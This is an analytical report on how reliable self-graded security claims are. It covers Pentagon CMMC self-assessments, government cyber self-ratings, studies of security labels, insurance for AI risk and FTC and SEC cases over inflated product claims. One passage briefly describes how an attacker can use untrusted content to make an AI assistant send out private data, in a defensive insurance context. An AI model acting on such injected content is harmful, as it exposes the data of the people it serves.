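For three years running, contractors reported scores that averaged below zero on a standard that was already compulsory, which is evidence against the idea that they routinely claim near-perfect scores. Even a contractor that scores +51 misses at least 13 requirements. However, contractors may give a pollster different scores from those they give the government.

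The jump from -12 to +51 in two years is harder to interpret. Contractors may have improved their security because the government was about to start checking it. They may also have graded themselves more generously because contracts had begun to depend on the result, or different companies may have answered the survey. The drop in confidence is consistent with more generous grading, but companies may also have lost confidence because they read the requirements more closely while preparing for an outside assessment and discovered that they had misunderstood them.

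The pollsters questioned the 302 contractors in May, before the Pentagon decided in July 2026 to suspend outside assessments. The suspension therefore can't have caused the doubts, although Infosecurity Magazine presents them as following it.

### The CMMC programme

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to address its reliance on self-reporting. The CMMC mostly keeps the existing security requirements and adds rules about who must check that they are met. The current version, which the department finalised in 2024, has three levels.

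| Level | For contractors that handle | Requirements | Planned assessment | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a contract | 15 basic ones | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 | An accredited outside assessor for many contractors, self-assessment for the rest | Self-assessment every three years |
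| 3 | Information for high-priority programmes | Additional ones against sophisticated attackers | Government assessors | Suspended |

A contractor must also affirm its compliance every year. At Level 2 it can pass with some gaps, as long as it closes them within 180 days.

The department planned four phases. The first began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Outside assessments at Level 2 were due to start a year later, assessments at Level 3 in November 2027 and full application in November 2028. But the department, now called the Department of War, announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it had suspended the second phase and all later milestones on 13 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) adds that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from current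 solicitations and existing contracts. The government will still assess selected contractors itself.

The programme therefore appears to remain in its first phase as of December 2026. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force has since outlined possible next steps. One option is a narrower restart of the second phase, but Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* said at the end of October that the department had approved no changes and set no new date.

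The official reason for the suspension was cost, especially for small companies. CSIS cites a Pentagon estimate of about $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration puts the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. On these rough figures, the assessment is about a sixth of the total. Most of the rest pays for security that contractors with sensitive information must have even without an outside assessment.

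This weakens the cost argument, and it is also evidence about the self-ratings. If an established contractor has to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on missing controls to prepare for an assessment, it didn't have the controls that its contracts already required. Some of these companies will have honestly reported low scores. Others are new to defence work, or handle no sensitive information and face the requirement only because a larger contractor passed it down. But a contractor that had accurately rated itself at 104 should have had little left to buy, so high costs would suggest that its rating was inflated.

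Outside assessment has its own weaknesses. By late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organisations, with 633 certified assessors, and the Government Accountability Office warned that the Pentagon hadn't shown they could meet demand. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department had no process for checking that the body authorising these organisations approved only qualified ones. Contractors also pay their assessors, just as safety valve makers pay the certifiers who produced the optimistic failure rates.

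The department could estimate how inflated the scores are by picking 200 contractors at random, having its own assessors grade them, and publishing the average difference from the filed scores. If the differences typically varied by 60 points from company to company, the average would be accurate to within about eight points. The assessments that continue can't replace this sample if the department selects contractors because it suspects them, since the results would have the same bias as the court cases.

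### Governments that grade themselves

Governments have the same problem with their own departments. Australia's Essential Eight is a list of eight protections, including prompt software updates, multi-factor login and regular backups. Agencies rate each protection from maturity level 0 to 3, and an agency's overall level is the lowest of its eight ratings. An agency with seven protections at level 2 and one at level 1 is at level 1 overall, so generously rating that one protection at level 2 would raise the overall level to 2.

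The Australian National Audit Office compared agencies' self-ratings with evidence in *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2021). It examined only the four protections, out of eight, that were compulsory at the time, and found that some agencies had reported protections as fully in place when they weren't. The auditors chose a handful of agencies, so their findings can't establish an error rate for the whole government.

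A later Australian figure shows how a grade can fall without security getting worse. The share of agencies reporting an overall level of 2 or higher fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that maintains the Essential Eight. The directorate had made the requirements stricter in between. An auditor who graded an agency under the new edition and compared the result with a self-rating from the old one could wrongly conclude that the agency had inflated its rating.

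In Britain, government departments assessed their own cyber security until April 2023, when the government introduced GovAssure. Under this scheme, a department rates its critical systems against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, and an independent reviewer then examines the ratings. In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), the National Audit Office reported that independent reviews of 58 critical systems had found significant gaps, with several basic controls at low maturity.

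The old self-assessments may well have been inflated, and that result is often taken as proof. But a list of gaps doesn't measure inflation unless it is compared with the department's own rating of the same system, because a department that had already reported the gaps would look just as bad. The 58 systems were also critical ones, so they may not resemble the rest. GovAssure still has the best design described here for comparing self-ratings with independent ones, because it produces two ratings of the same system on the same scale, a short time apart. Publishing the average difference between them, without naming any system, would reveal little to attackers.

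### Why two grades differ

A gap between two grades can have at least five causes, and each leaves different traces.

| Cause | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The owner lied | Records from the time show that the owner knew the control was missing |
| The owner misread the scale | The same mistake recurs across similar requirements, and some mistakes make the grade too low |
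| The grades cover different systems | The two assessors' lists of machines and users don't match |
| The system changed | Dated records show that a control worked at the first grading and had stopped by the second |
| The second assessor was stricter, or used a newer edition | Both agree about the facts but grade them differently |

Many of the smaller gaps probably come from misreading the scales, which are hard to apply and mostly filled in by non-specialists. Microsoft's ratings of its own Agent Governance Toolkit contain errors in both directions, which suggests carelessness more than deceit. But honest mistakes can still push grades upwards on average, because managers are more likely to correct underestimates than overestimates. A manager who gets a surprisingly low score will check the arithmetic and look for controls the team forgot to count, but is more likely to file a surprisingly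 high score without checking it.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Penalties may deter someone who lies, but they won't help someone who mistakenly believes that half a control earns half the points. Clear definitions with worked examples would help with that mistake but wouldn't stop deliberate lying. An honest mistake can also become a false claim if the owner learns the truth and doesn't correct the grade, as in the MORSECORP case.

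### Checks that catch inflation early

A buyer can start by asking which requirements the supplier doesn't meet. A contractor with a score of 104 has lost six points and should be able to name the unmet requirements within a minute. If it can't, nobody worked out the score properly. A buyer can ask the same question of an AI vendor that claims "nine of ten" or "partial".

A buyer can next ask for the written description of the system that the grade covers, and its date. A contractor is supposed to base its self-assessment on a security plan for each system. MORSECORP admitted that it had no consolidated plans from January 2018 to January 2021, the month it filed its score of 104. A buyer who had asked when the company wrote its plan would have had good reason to doubt the score. At Georgia Tech, asking for the list of machines covered by its score of 98 might have been enough to raise similar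 doubt.

Spot checks take little effort and work well against large errors. If 86 of a contractor's 110 requirements are unmet and a buyer checks five at random, the chance that all five are met is about one in 3,000. Smaller errors need more checks. If a contractor wrongly counts 20 of the 110 as met, five random checks find at least one error about 64% of the time, and ten find one about 88% of the time. The buyer must choose which requirements to check, since a contractor will offer its best ones.

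The people who run the controls often know when a grade is wrong. Before an executive signs the total, a company can ask them privately how sure they are of each rating and look first at the ratings they doubt. That way, the company can learn of a wrong grade from its security team before the Justice Department finds it.

Contracts can deal with slow corrections by giving suppliers a deadline, such as 30 days, to report any outside result lower than the grade they filed. When the new grade arrives, buyers should keep the old one, along with both dates and the edition of the scale, because overwriting it destroys the evidence of how far off the supplier's grade was.

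AI labs could produce such pairs with little extra work. Before outside testers begin, a lab could record the refusal rate it expects them to find, seal the prediction, and publish it next to their result. One wrong prediction would mean little, but if the lab's predictions were too high in eight releases out of ten, readers would have reason to discount its claims that no outsider had tested.

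## Whether graded labels change what buyers do

An accurate grade reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. No study appears to have tested graded labels on AI safeguards, so most of the evidence comes from labels on smart speakers, fridges and websites. Experiments can show whether a label changes what people choose, though usually only in hypothetical purchases. Sales records cover real purchases but rarely show whether the label caused them. The evidence on companies, which buy most security products, comes mainly from surveys.

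### When a label separates good sellers from bad

Suppose buyers would pay $10 per employee for a good email filter and $4 for a bad one, but can't tell them apart. If half the filters on sale are good, buyers will pay about $7 for any of them. A good filter costs its vendor $8 to provide and a bad one costs $2, so vendors of good filters lose money at $7 and leave. Once buyers realise that only bad filters are left, the price falls to $4. Nobody can now buy a good filter, although many buyers would have paid $10 for one and vendors could have provided it for $8. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

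A label can bring good vendors back to the market, but only if it is harder for bad vendors to get than for good ones. A filter that buyers believe is good sells for $6 more than one they believe is bad, so if vendors can award themselves the label on a web page, all of them will. Buyers then can't use it to tell good filters from bad ones.

Now suppose a laboratory awards the label, each test costs the vendor $1 per employee, and good filters always pass. A bad filter that passes by luck one time in four needs four attempts on average, so its vendor spends $4 to gain $6 and keeps trying. If it passes only one time in ten, the label costs $10 on average and isn't worth pursuing. The vendor breaks even at a pass rate of one in six. Unlimited retakes can therefore ruin a fairly good test, unless the laboratory also publishes the failures.

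A pass-or-fail label gives vendors no reason to do better than the pass mark, while grades encourage them to keep improving if buyers will pay more for an A than for a D. In theory the scheme can be voluntary, but only if buyers treat a missing grade as a bad sign. The best vendor shows its grade, the second best then shows its own so that buyers don't assume it is worse, and so on until only the worst vendors show none.

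### What shoppers choose in experiments

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (2020), Johnson, Blythe and colleagues asked 2,918 British adults to imagine buying internet-connected security cameras, TVs, thermostats and wearables. Each time, participants could choose one of three versions of a device, or none. The versions differed in price, features and whether they had a security label. Each participant saw only one of seven labels, and afterwards estimated how likely it was that hackers could get into a device with that label.

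| Label | Odds of choosing the device, compared with no label | Estimated chance that it can be hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 3.56 | 43% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 58% |
| Grade G | 0.84 | 63% |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 | 44% |
| Facts: long update support, no data sharing, security icon | 5.46 | 49% |
| The same facts without the icon | 5.21 | 51% |
| Facts: short update support, data shared with third parties | 2.09 | 55% |

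The odds are averages over the four devices. Odds of 3.56 mean that someone choosing between two otherwise identical devices would pick the labelled one about 78% of the time. Premium features had a much bigger effect, with odds of 11.8, which means the device with them would be picked about 92% of the time.

Grade D, the middle of a seven-point scale, still made people more likely to choose a device. Even grade G, the lowest, significantly deterred them only when the device was a security camera. So a vendor with a mediocre product may gain from showing an honest grade, as long as its rivals show none. The experiment didn't measure how much business a D would lose to an A, because no participant saw the two side by side. This is a serious gap, since the main reason to have grades is to let buyers compare them.

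Few participants seem to have wondered who awarded the grade. Of the 250 who commented on the graded labels, 48% wanted to know more about what the grades meant, how security was measured or which risks the label covered. Only 4%, about ten people, asked for details such as whether the maker had graded its own product. The comments were optional, so others may have had the same question, but a label probably shouldn't rely on shoppers to ask about the evidence behind it.

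People can easily overstate how much they would pay for security when they aren't spending real money. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to remove this bias. They told American participants that they could earn a discount coupon for a new device, and that one of their answers, picked at random, would decide which version they got. This gave participants a reason to answer honestly. The coupon didn't exist, and the researchers later explained this and paid everyone $10.

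In the final stage, 50 people compared versions of a $60 smart speaker. They would pay about $38 more for the one with the most protective label than for the one with the least protective label. The exact figure is doubtful, because the same people would pay $22.83 more for no label than for the least protective label, and $33.63 more for the most protective label than for no label, which adds up to $56.46.

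They were also unusually well-informed shoppers, because the researchers kept only those who understood every term on the label. In an earlier stage with 130 people, 60% of the definitions given for "no access control" were wrong. Nearly everyone who got it wrong thought it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device, when it meant that the owner couldn't control who used it. A shopper with that misunderstanding might pay extra for a device without access control.

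The most important result is that participants preferred a speaker with no security information to one with a bad label. Fifteen of the 50 explained that they would assume an unlabelled speaker was much like the others on the market. If buyers think this way, a maker with poor security does best by leaving its product unlabelled, and a voluntary scheme won't reveal the problem. Emami-Naeini and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory labels.

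The British participants, by contrast, preferred a label with unfavourable facts to no label. But those facts were milder, namely that updates would end sooner and that the maker would share data. The American label also listed a lack of security updates and access control. Buyers may accept a disclosed weakness but still reject a product whose label lists several serious ones.

A third experiment suggests that disclosing a figure honestly can make people less willing to buy. In Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues' *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*, 1,371 people each judged three of 33 label facts, one at a time. One fact was that the maker fixes security flaws within a month on average. It made the device seem riskier and made people less willing to buy it, because most of them wanted fixes within days. The researchers had expected it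 to reassure people, since industry guidelines suggest a month for the most severe flaws.

A vendor that publishes a 60% quarantine rate could get the same reaction from buyers who had assumed filters catch everything. The number needs a comparison, such as the range that rival filters achieve in the same test.

Facts on the label also changed people's perception of a device's risk more than their willingness to buy it. Multi-factor login, for example, greatly reduced perceived risk but had a weaker effect on willingness to buy. In the later price study, people would pay no more for it than for a password, mainly because it is a nuisance to use. The researchers expect these effects are exaggerated, because a fact shown alone in a survey gets more attention than it would in a shop.

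Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 people for *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*. Participants at first thought that labels with more information would help them more, but after comparing products they moved towards labels that took less effort to read. A short grade that points to the full claim would serve both preferences and let a procurement team read the details.

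### How the scale is drawn

The same product can seem better or worse depending on the scale used to grade it. The European Union's energy label, for example, originally ran from A to G, but as appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ at the top. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, tested this change on German consumers, who made 2,244 hypothetical choices between televisions. Energy efficiency mattered less to people who saw the extended scale than to those who saw A to G. One likely reason is that A+ sounds like the top grade even when two grades are above it.

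The groups had only 90 and 97 people, and the new scale was unfamiliar at the time, but a larger study of the opposite change supports the finding. In 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale and left A empty for better fridges to come, so the best existing ones went from A+++ to B at most. Before the change, Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021) tested both labels on 1,099 people in Germany for *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*. People valued the most efficient fridges more when they were graded B on the new scale than when they were graded A+++ on the old one. This effect disappeared when both labels appeared together.

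As AI safeguards improve, anyone who grades them will face the same choice between adding a new top grade and moving every existing grade down. Moving grades down probably works better, but unlike adding a grade, it annoys makers whose A+++ becomes a B. The German results also suggest replacing old grades quickly, since showing last year's rating beside this year's on a product page may cancel the effect of the new one. The old grade can be kept in an archive for auditors.

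### What people buy in shops

Actual fridge purchases changed less than the experiments might suggest. In *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025) studied sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022. After the new label was introduced, the average energy use of fridges bought fell by 3.3% to 4.2%, allowing for differences in size and other features. They don't attribute this fall to the label, because other things changed too.

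To isolate the label's effect, the researchers modelled how buyers choose. They took the fridges on sale in the last month of the old label and predicted what people would have bought if the same fridges had carried the new one. Predicted energy use fell by 0.7% in France and 2.2% in Germany, with the other two countries in between. They then modelled a ban on the two worst grades, with E-grade fridges replacing the banned ones. This cut predicted energy use by 9.6% to 15.5% but raised prices by 6.4% to 9.4%.

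The comparison slightly understates the label's effect, because the model leaves out any better fridges that makers designed to earn a higher grade. The gap is still large, though. If a weak safeguard can lead to serious harm, a minimum standard will probably do more to prevent it than a grade that leaves buyers free to choose the weak safeguard.

Evidence from Dutch sales of connected devices looks more encouraging. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) combines sales data from a large online shop with security and privacy ratings from the Netherlands' main consumer association. A 1.5-point increase on the ten-point rating scale was associated with 56% higher sales, after adjusting for price and some other factors. The association was weaker at higher prices.

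It is unclear how buyers could have responded to these ratings. The association has about 420,000 member households, but the ratings were unrelated to customers' scores in the online shops, so most customers probably couldn't judge a device's security for themselves. Well-known brands may simply have both better security and higher sales. Vetrivel and colleagues say their study can't establish a cause.

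They also looked at information buyers could see, after a Dutch government mandate led online shops to show how long a device would get updates. Devices with complete information in the shop that supplied the sales data sold 69% more than similar devices without it. Again, this may be because better makers both fill in the form and sell more. Such a mandate achieves little if nobody checks that shops comply. Only 27.8% of the product links had complete information in at least one of the two shops the researchers checked, and 4.3% had it in both.

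### Singapore's four levels

Singapore has had a graded security label for connected devices since 2020. Level 1 requires basics such as a unique default password and software updates, and Level 4 is the highest. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, reported in *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) that 870 products had earned a label by mid-February 2026.

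That total doesn't measure how much buyers want the label. The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but home routers must meet Level 1 to go on sale, so some of the 870 are labelled because the law requires it. The total also doesn't show how many products reached each level. Among the newest entries in CSA's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, the product list kept by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, nine of ten routers labelled on 12 and 13 February 2026 were at Level 2, above the legal minimum.

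All nine came from Asus, and less than three weeks later the government announced that it would make Level 2 compulsory for routers, which it expects to do by the end of 2027. The nine labels last until February 2029, so Asus may have needed Level 2 anyway to keep selling those routers for the life of the labels. The labels therefore may not show that grading encouraged Asus to aim higher.

The ministry now considers Level 1 too weak against attacks on encryption, logins and stored data. It mentions a 2025 international operation that found attackers had infected over 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers. It doesn't say how many were routers or whether any of those had a label, so the figure can't show whether Level 1 helped.

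When a level becomes compulsory, its label no longer helps buyers tell products apart. Every new router in Singapore meets Level 1, so only a label of Level 2 or above is informative, and soon only Level 3 or above will be. From 2014, nobody could sell a new fridge graded below A+ in Europe, but grades A to D stayed on the label and made the worst legal fridge look good. Minimum standards still protect people who never read labels, but each time the minimum rises, the scale needs new grades above it or a reset.

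The agency judges the scheme by the number of labelled products, their movement to higher levels and public awareness of the label, according to Cybersecurity Magazine. None of these measures whether a higher level increases sales or prevents attacks. There is limited evidence on early prices. The Straits Times' *Three Singapore smart home hub, Wi-Fi router brands carry new cyber-security label* reported that the first four labelled products cost about as much as unlabelled ones. All four were at Level 1, so they had little extra security to justify a higher price.

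### A seal that untrustworthy sites wanted most

Bad sellers have the most to gain from looking trustworthy, so a label that is easy to get may attract them more than it attracts good sellers. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman used SiteAdvisor safety ratings to compare certified and uncertified sites among more than 500,000 popular ones. He found that 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites, so an untrustworthy site was roughly twice as likely as a trustworthy one to hold the seal.

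Edelman argues in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that TRUSTe's checks were too lax to keep out dubious sites. Those sites had a strong reason to apply for a seal, while honest sites with a good reputation had little need of one.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both statements could be true without answering the criticism, because a certifier that rejects 12% of a bad pool of applicants may still certify a group that is worse than average, and a site can improve and still be untrustworthy.

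TRUSTe's better defence is that its standards covered how sites handled personal information, while SiteAdvisor rated their safety more broadly, so a site could honestly meet one standard and fail the other. But a visitor who sees the word "trust" on a seal is unlikely to read it as a narrow claim about privacy policies. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were fine, so the seal was more a poor guide to safety than a sign of danger.

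Edelman measured which sites had the seal but not whether visitors relied on it. Any who did would have been more likely to pick an unsafe site. Vendors' self-awarded ticks for AI risks could have the same problem, since they are even easier to get. Nobody seems to have checked whether the products with the most ticks are worse than the rest.

### Companies as buyers

Unlike shoppers, companies employ specialists, can ask a vendor for test reports and can often try a product before paying. A company choosing between two email filters could send the same 200 malicious emails through both. If one quarantined 60% and the other 40%, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance, and the company wouldn't need either vendor's label to choose between them.

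Many security professionals still judge products by their ATT&CK coverage. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate how well their security products worked. They had already deployed these products, so the figure doesn't show that better coverage leads to sales. Coverage may affect the next purchase, though, because consultants now audit companies' ATT&CK coverage, and the obvious remedy for a gap is another product.

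The three commercial rule sets described earlier show how coverage figures could mislead a buyer. If a company that uses Carbon Black's rules added Splunk's and Elastic's, its technique coverage would rise from 55% to 72%. Because vendors label behaviour inconsistently, part of that increase would be new labels for attacks the company could already detect. A consultant could still present the full increase as a strong case for buying two more products.

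Labels seem to influence some company purchases, though the evidence is indirect. Vendors keep advertising 100% scores in MITRE's tests, which suggests they think the scores sway buyers, but they could be wrong. ESET also claims that vendors lose deals by staying out of the tests, though it takes part in them itself. A grade has its clearest effect when the buyer makes it a condition of sale, as the Pentagon does with CMMC. The requirement changes who may bid, whether or not Pentagon officials find the grade informative.

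### What insurers could do with grades

Insurers have the strongest reason to learn which grades are reliable, because they pay when a safeguard fails. An insurer that lowered premiums for customers whose controls had good grades would lose money if the grades were worthless, and would soon stop offering the discount. Virkud and colleagues mention that insurers might consider ATT&CK coverage when setting premiums. That would be a mistake unless insurers first compared coverage with their own claims records, because coverage is a poor measure of detection.

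Insurers are still deciding which AI risks to cover at all. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat, including all ten on OWASP's agentic list, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They recorded whether each one expressly covers the threat, excludes it, leaves it unclear or takes no public position. Some insurers now sell policies for AI errors, while others add clauses excluding AI altogether.

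A liability policy that excludes every loss "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" doesn't reward good safeguards, because a company with excellent controls gets no more cover for those losses than a company with none. Grades can affect insurance only where an insurer is willing to cover the risk and to distinguish between customers.

Insurers also make coverage claims in their marketing. Leung and colleagues count a threat as expressly covered if a product page names it, even though the contract may cover less. They warn that a rule based on contract wording would count substantially fewer threats as covered. A company could therefore buy a filter and an insurance policy that are both marketed as covering prompt injection, then suffer an attack that gets past the filter and that the policy doesn't cover.

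Their map shows what insurers say they will cover but not what they charge, so it can't show whether a better-graded control lowers the premium. It does suggest where a grade might matter. They single out AI systems that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, because an attacker can use the untrusted content to make the system send out the private data. They argue that such systems need controls before they need insurance. The hypothetical email assistant has all three abilities. An insurer would learn more by asking whether the assistant can send files to strangers than by asking how many OWASP risks its filter covers.

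### How to test labels for AI safeguards

Researchers could adapt the price experiment with smart speakers to AI safeguards. They would ask people who buy security products for companies to choose between two email filters, one that quarantines 60% of malicious emails and one that quarantines 40%. One group would see only a tick for each filter, a second would see grades, and a third would see a sentence with the rate, the scope and the source of the evidence.

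The researchers would pay each buyer according to how well the chosen filter performed on new attacks, so that the choice mattered. Buyers who see two identical ticks can only guess, so about half should pick the better filter. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 66%. It should also include rounds in which the weaker filter has a tick and the better one has an accurate number, because vendors fear this comparison when they decide what to publish.

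A test on real buyers would be cheaper still. For a few months, OWASP could show half the visitors to its product directory the current risk codes and the other half the same codes with an action label and an evidence grade, then compare which products each group clicked on. The clicks would show whether buyers looking for a control that blocks an attack still spend time on one that only records it, though they wouldn't show what those buyers went on to purchase.

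## What regulators and courts do with graded claims

Regulators can punish a company for a false claim about a safeguard, or they can require a grade before a company sells a product or bids for a contract. For AI products, the best-documented cases involve false claims.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive selling, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against companies that mislead investors. Most of the cases below ended in settlements or agency orders, so no court tested the agency's account of the facts.

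### A number taken from the wrong test

Workado sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the model behind the tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado took its 98.3% from their results on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company never tested the tool on that kind of text.

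The students had tested their model on non-academic text and published the results. The model's best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of AI-written texts. The FTC relies on the second figure when it calls the tool barely better than a coin toss.

That comparison is too harsh. Accuracy is the share of all texts judged correctly, while the 53.2% is the share of AI texts judged correctly. Flipping a coin would catch half of the AI texts, but it would also wrongly flag half of the human ones. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% accuracy come from one test with equal numbers of AI and human texts, the students' model correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts. The fair comparison is between accuracies of 98.3% and 74.5%, which is still a large gap.

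Workado could have honestly kept its accuracy figure by advertising "98.3% accurate on research abstracts, with ChatGPT as the only AI tested," but few marketers would probably have subscribed on that basis.

The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a draft that would also require Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making such a claim. This requirement comes close to a compulsory evidence grade, although the FTC's summary of the final order doesn't mention it. The draft included no fine.

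### Claims of perfect performance

Evolv makes weapons scanners that people walk through at schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, it advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

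A scanner can detect nearly every threat if it is allowed to raise many false alarms, or avoid nearly all false alarms if it is allowed to miss many threats. Its detection rate should therefore be reported with the false alarm rate at the same setting, as in MITRE's tests.

The FTC also objected to Evolv's description of a sports safety centre's report as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to the summary of the complaint in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report and withheld a 52-page one, in which the scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives. A buyer who believed the report was independent would have given it the top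 evidence grade, though it deserved little more credit than a test by Evolv itself.

Evolv agreed to stop making misleading claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but it did not have to refund what they had already paid. Ferguson explains that, under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the FTC can't recover money for past violations using the provision it relied on here. He thinks even the right to cancel is at the edge of the agency's authority. The FTC can seek refunds under another provision, but a vendor tempted to exaggerate may reasonably expect to keep much of the revenue.

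IntelliVision sold facial recognition software, mostly to manufacturers and large integrators, so its case shows that the FTC also pursues claims made to businesses. The company said its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. According to the FTC's complaint, IntelliVision's algorithms ranked outside the top 100 in public tests by NIST, the US standards institute, on one measure, how often software fails to match two images of the same person. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used about 100,000.

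The company's boldest claim was that photos and videos could not fool its system. The FTC didn't need to show that anyone had fooled it, because the FTC also treats a claim as deceptive if the company lacked adequate evidence when making the claim. A vendor that advertises a 95% block rate without testing it can therefore break the law even if a later test confirms the figure.

The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) defines the evidence that IntelliVision now needs. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts in the field generally accept as accurate. The testers may work for the company, so the standard does not require independent assessment. But IntelliVision must also document its methods, the images it used and anything that contradicts the results. A similar duty would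 have required Evolv to keep a record of the 58% figure, but not to publish it.

### What companies tell investors

The SEC applies older rules against fraud to claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had told clients that they used AI in ways they did not. The two firms paid $400,000 in total.

Presto Automation's case centered on a performance figure. Presto sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants and said that it eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC, staff in countries such as the Philippines and India processed the vast majority of orders in the version that used Presto's own technology. Cooley PubCo (2025), a law firm's blog, adds that the first version with this technology needed a person to enter every order, and a more advanced pilot needed one for about 70%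 of orders. Presto had described "non-intervention" rates of 95%, which fit the SEC's account only if the people entering the orders didn't count as intervening.

A vendor could use the same trick with an AI safeguard by reporting that its filter handles 95% of malicious emails "automatically" while contractors read most of them. The customer might get the same protection, but that protection would depend on how many contractors the vendor employs, and they would be reading the customer's email.

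The SEC's case against SolarWinds is the most useful one for assessing wording, because a judge ruled on which of the company's statements could support a fraud claim. SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, disclosed in December 2020 that attackers had planted a vulnerability in its main product. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. The SEC sued the company and its security chief in October 2023.

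SolarWinds had posted a Security Statement on its website saying that it limited employees' access to its network, enforced a password policy and followed NIST's cybersecurity framework. According to *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024), the SEC alleged that the company had given employees access to the entire network "on a largely indiscriminate basis", and that a researcher had warned it that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was public. In July 2024 the judge let the claims about the Security Statement proceed. SolarWinds had argued that it wrote the statement for customers and not investors, but the judge ruled that false statements on a public website can amount to securities fraud. The same reasoning could apply to a coverage table on a listed company's product page.

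The judge dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's security because those statements were "non-actionable corporate puffery", too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

At that stage the judge only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, would amount to fraud, and nobody later decided whether they were true. In November 2025 the SEC announced in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it was dropping the case permanently "in the exercise of its discretion", and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

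### Which wording led to action

| Claim | Company | What the agency set against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.3% accuracy | Workado | 74.5% at best on non-academic text | FTC order |
| Detects all weapons | Evolv | A missed knife | Settlement |
| "Fully independent" testing | Evolv | The company's own part in the test and report | Settlement |
| Zero gender or racial bias | IntelliVision | Error rates that differed between groups | FTC order |
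| Eliminates human order taking | Presto | People processed most orders | SEC order |
| Limits on access and a password policy | SolarWinds | Internal warnings that practice was different | Judge let the claim proceed; SEC dropped it |
| General praise of its own security | SolarWinds | The same failings | Judge dismissed the claim |

Most claims in the table contain numbers or absolutes because these are easy to disprove. One missed knife disproves "all weapons", but a control that "helps mitigate" a risk can still fail in any single case. Claims without numbers can also be risky. SolarWinds's statement about access had none, but it described a practice that an investigator could check against the company's records.

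Security vendors make both specific and vague claims. Cequence promises to block injected instructions before they reach the model, which a tester could check. Microsoft's "can help address" would be much harder to disprove. A tick beside LLM01 is somewhere in between, since the vendor is definitely claiming something but doesn't specify what.

### Whether enforcement rewards vagueness

If regulators punish only precise claims, a careful lawyer will tell a vendor to delete its numbers. The SolarWinds ruling supports this worry, because the vaguest statements were the safest. But the cases are inconclusive, because agencies with limited staff will choose claims they can easily disprove. The lack of a case here against "helps mitigate" therefore doesn't show that the phrase is lawful.

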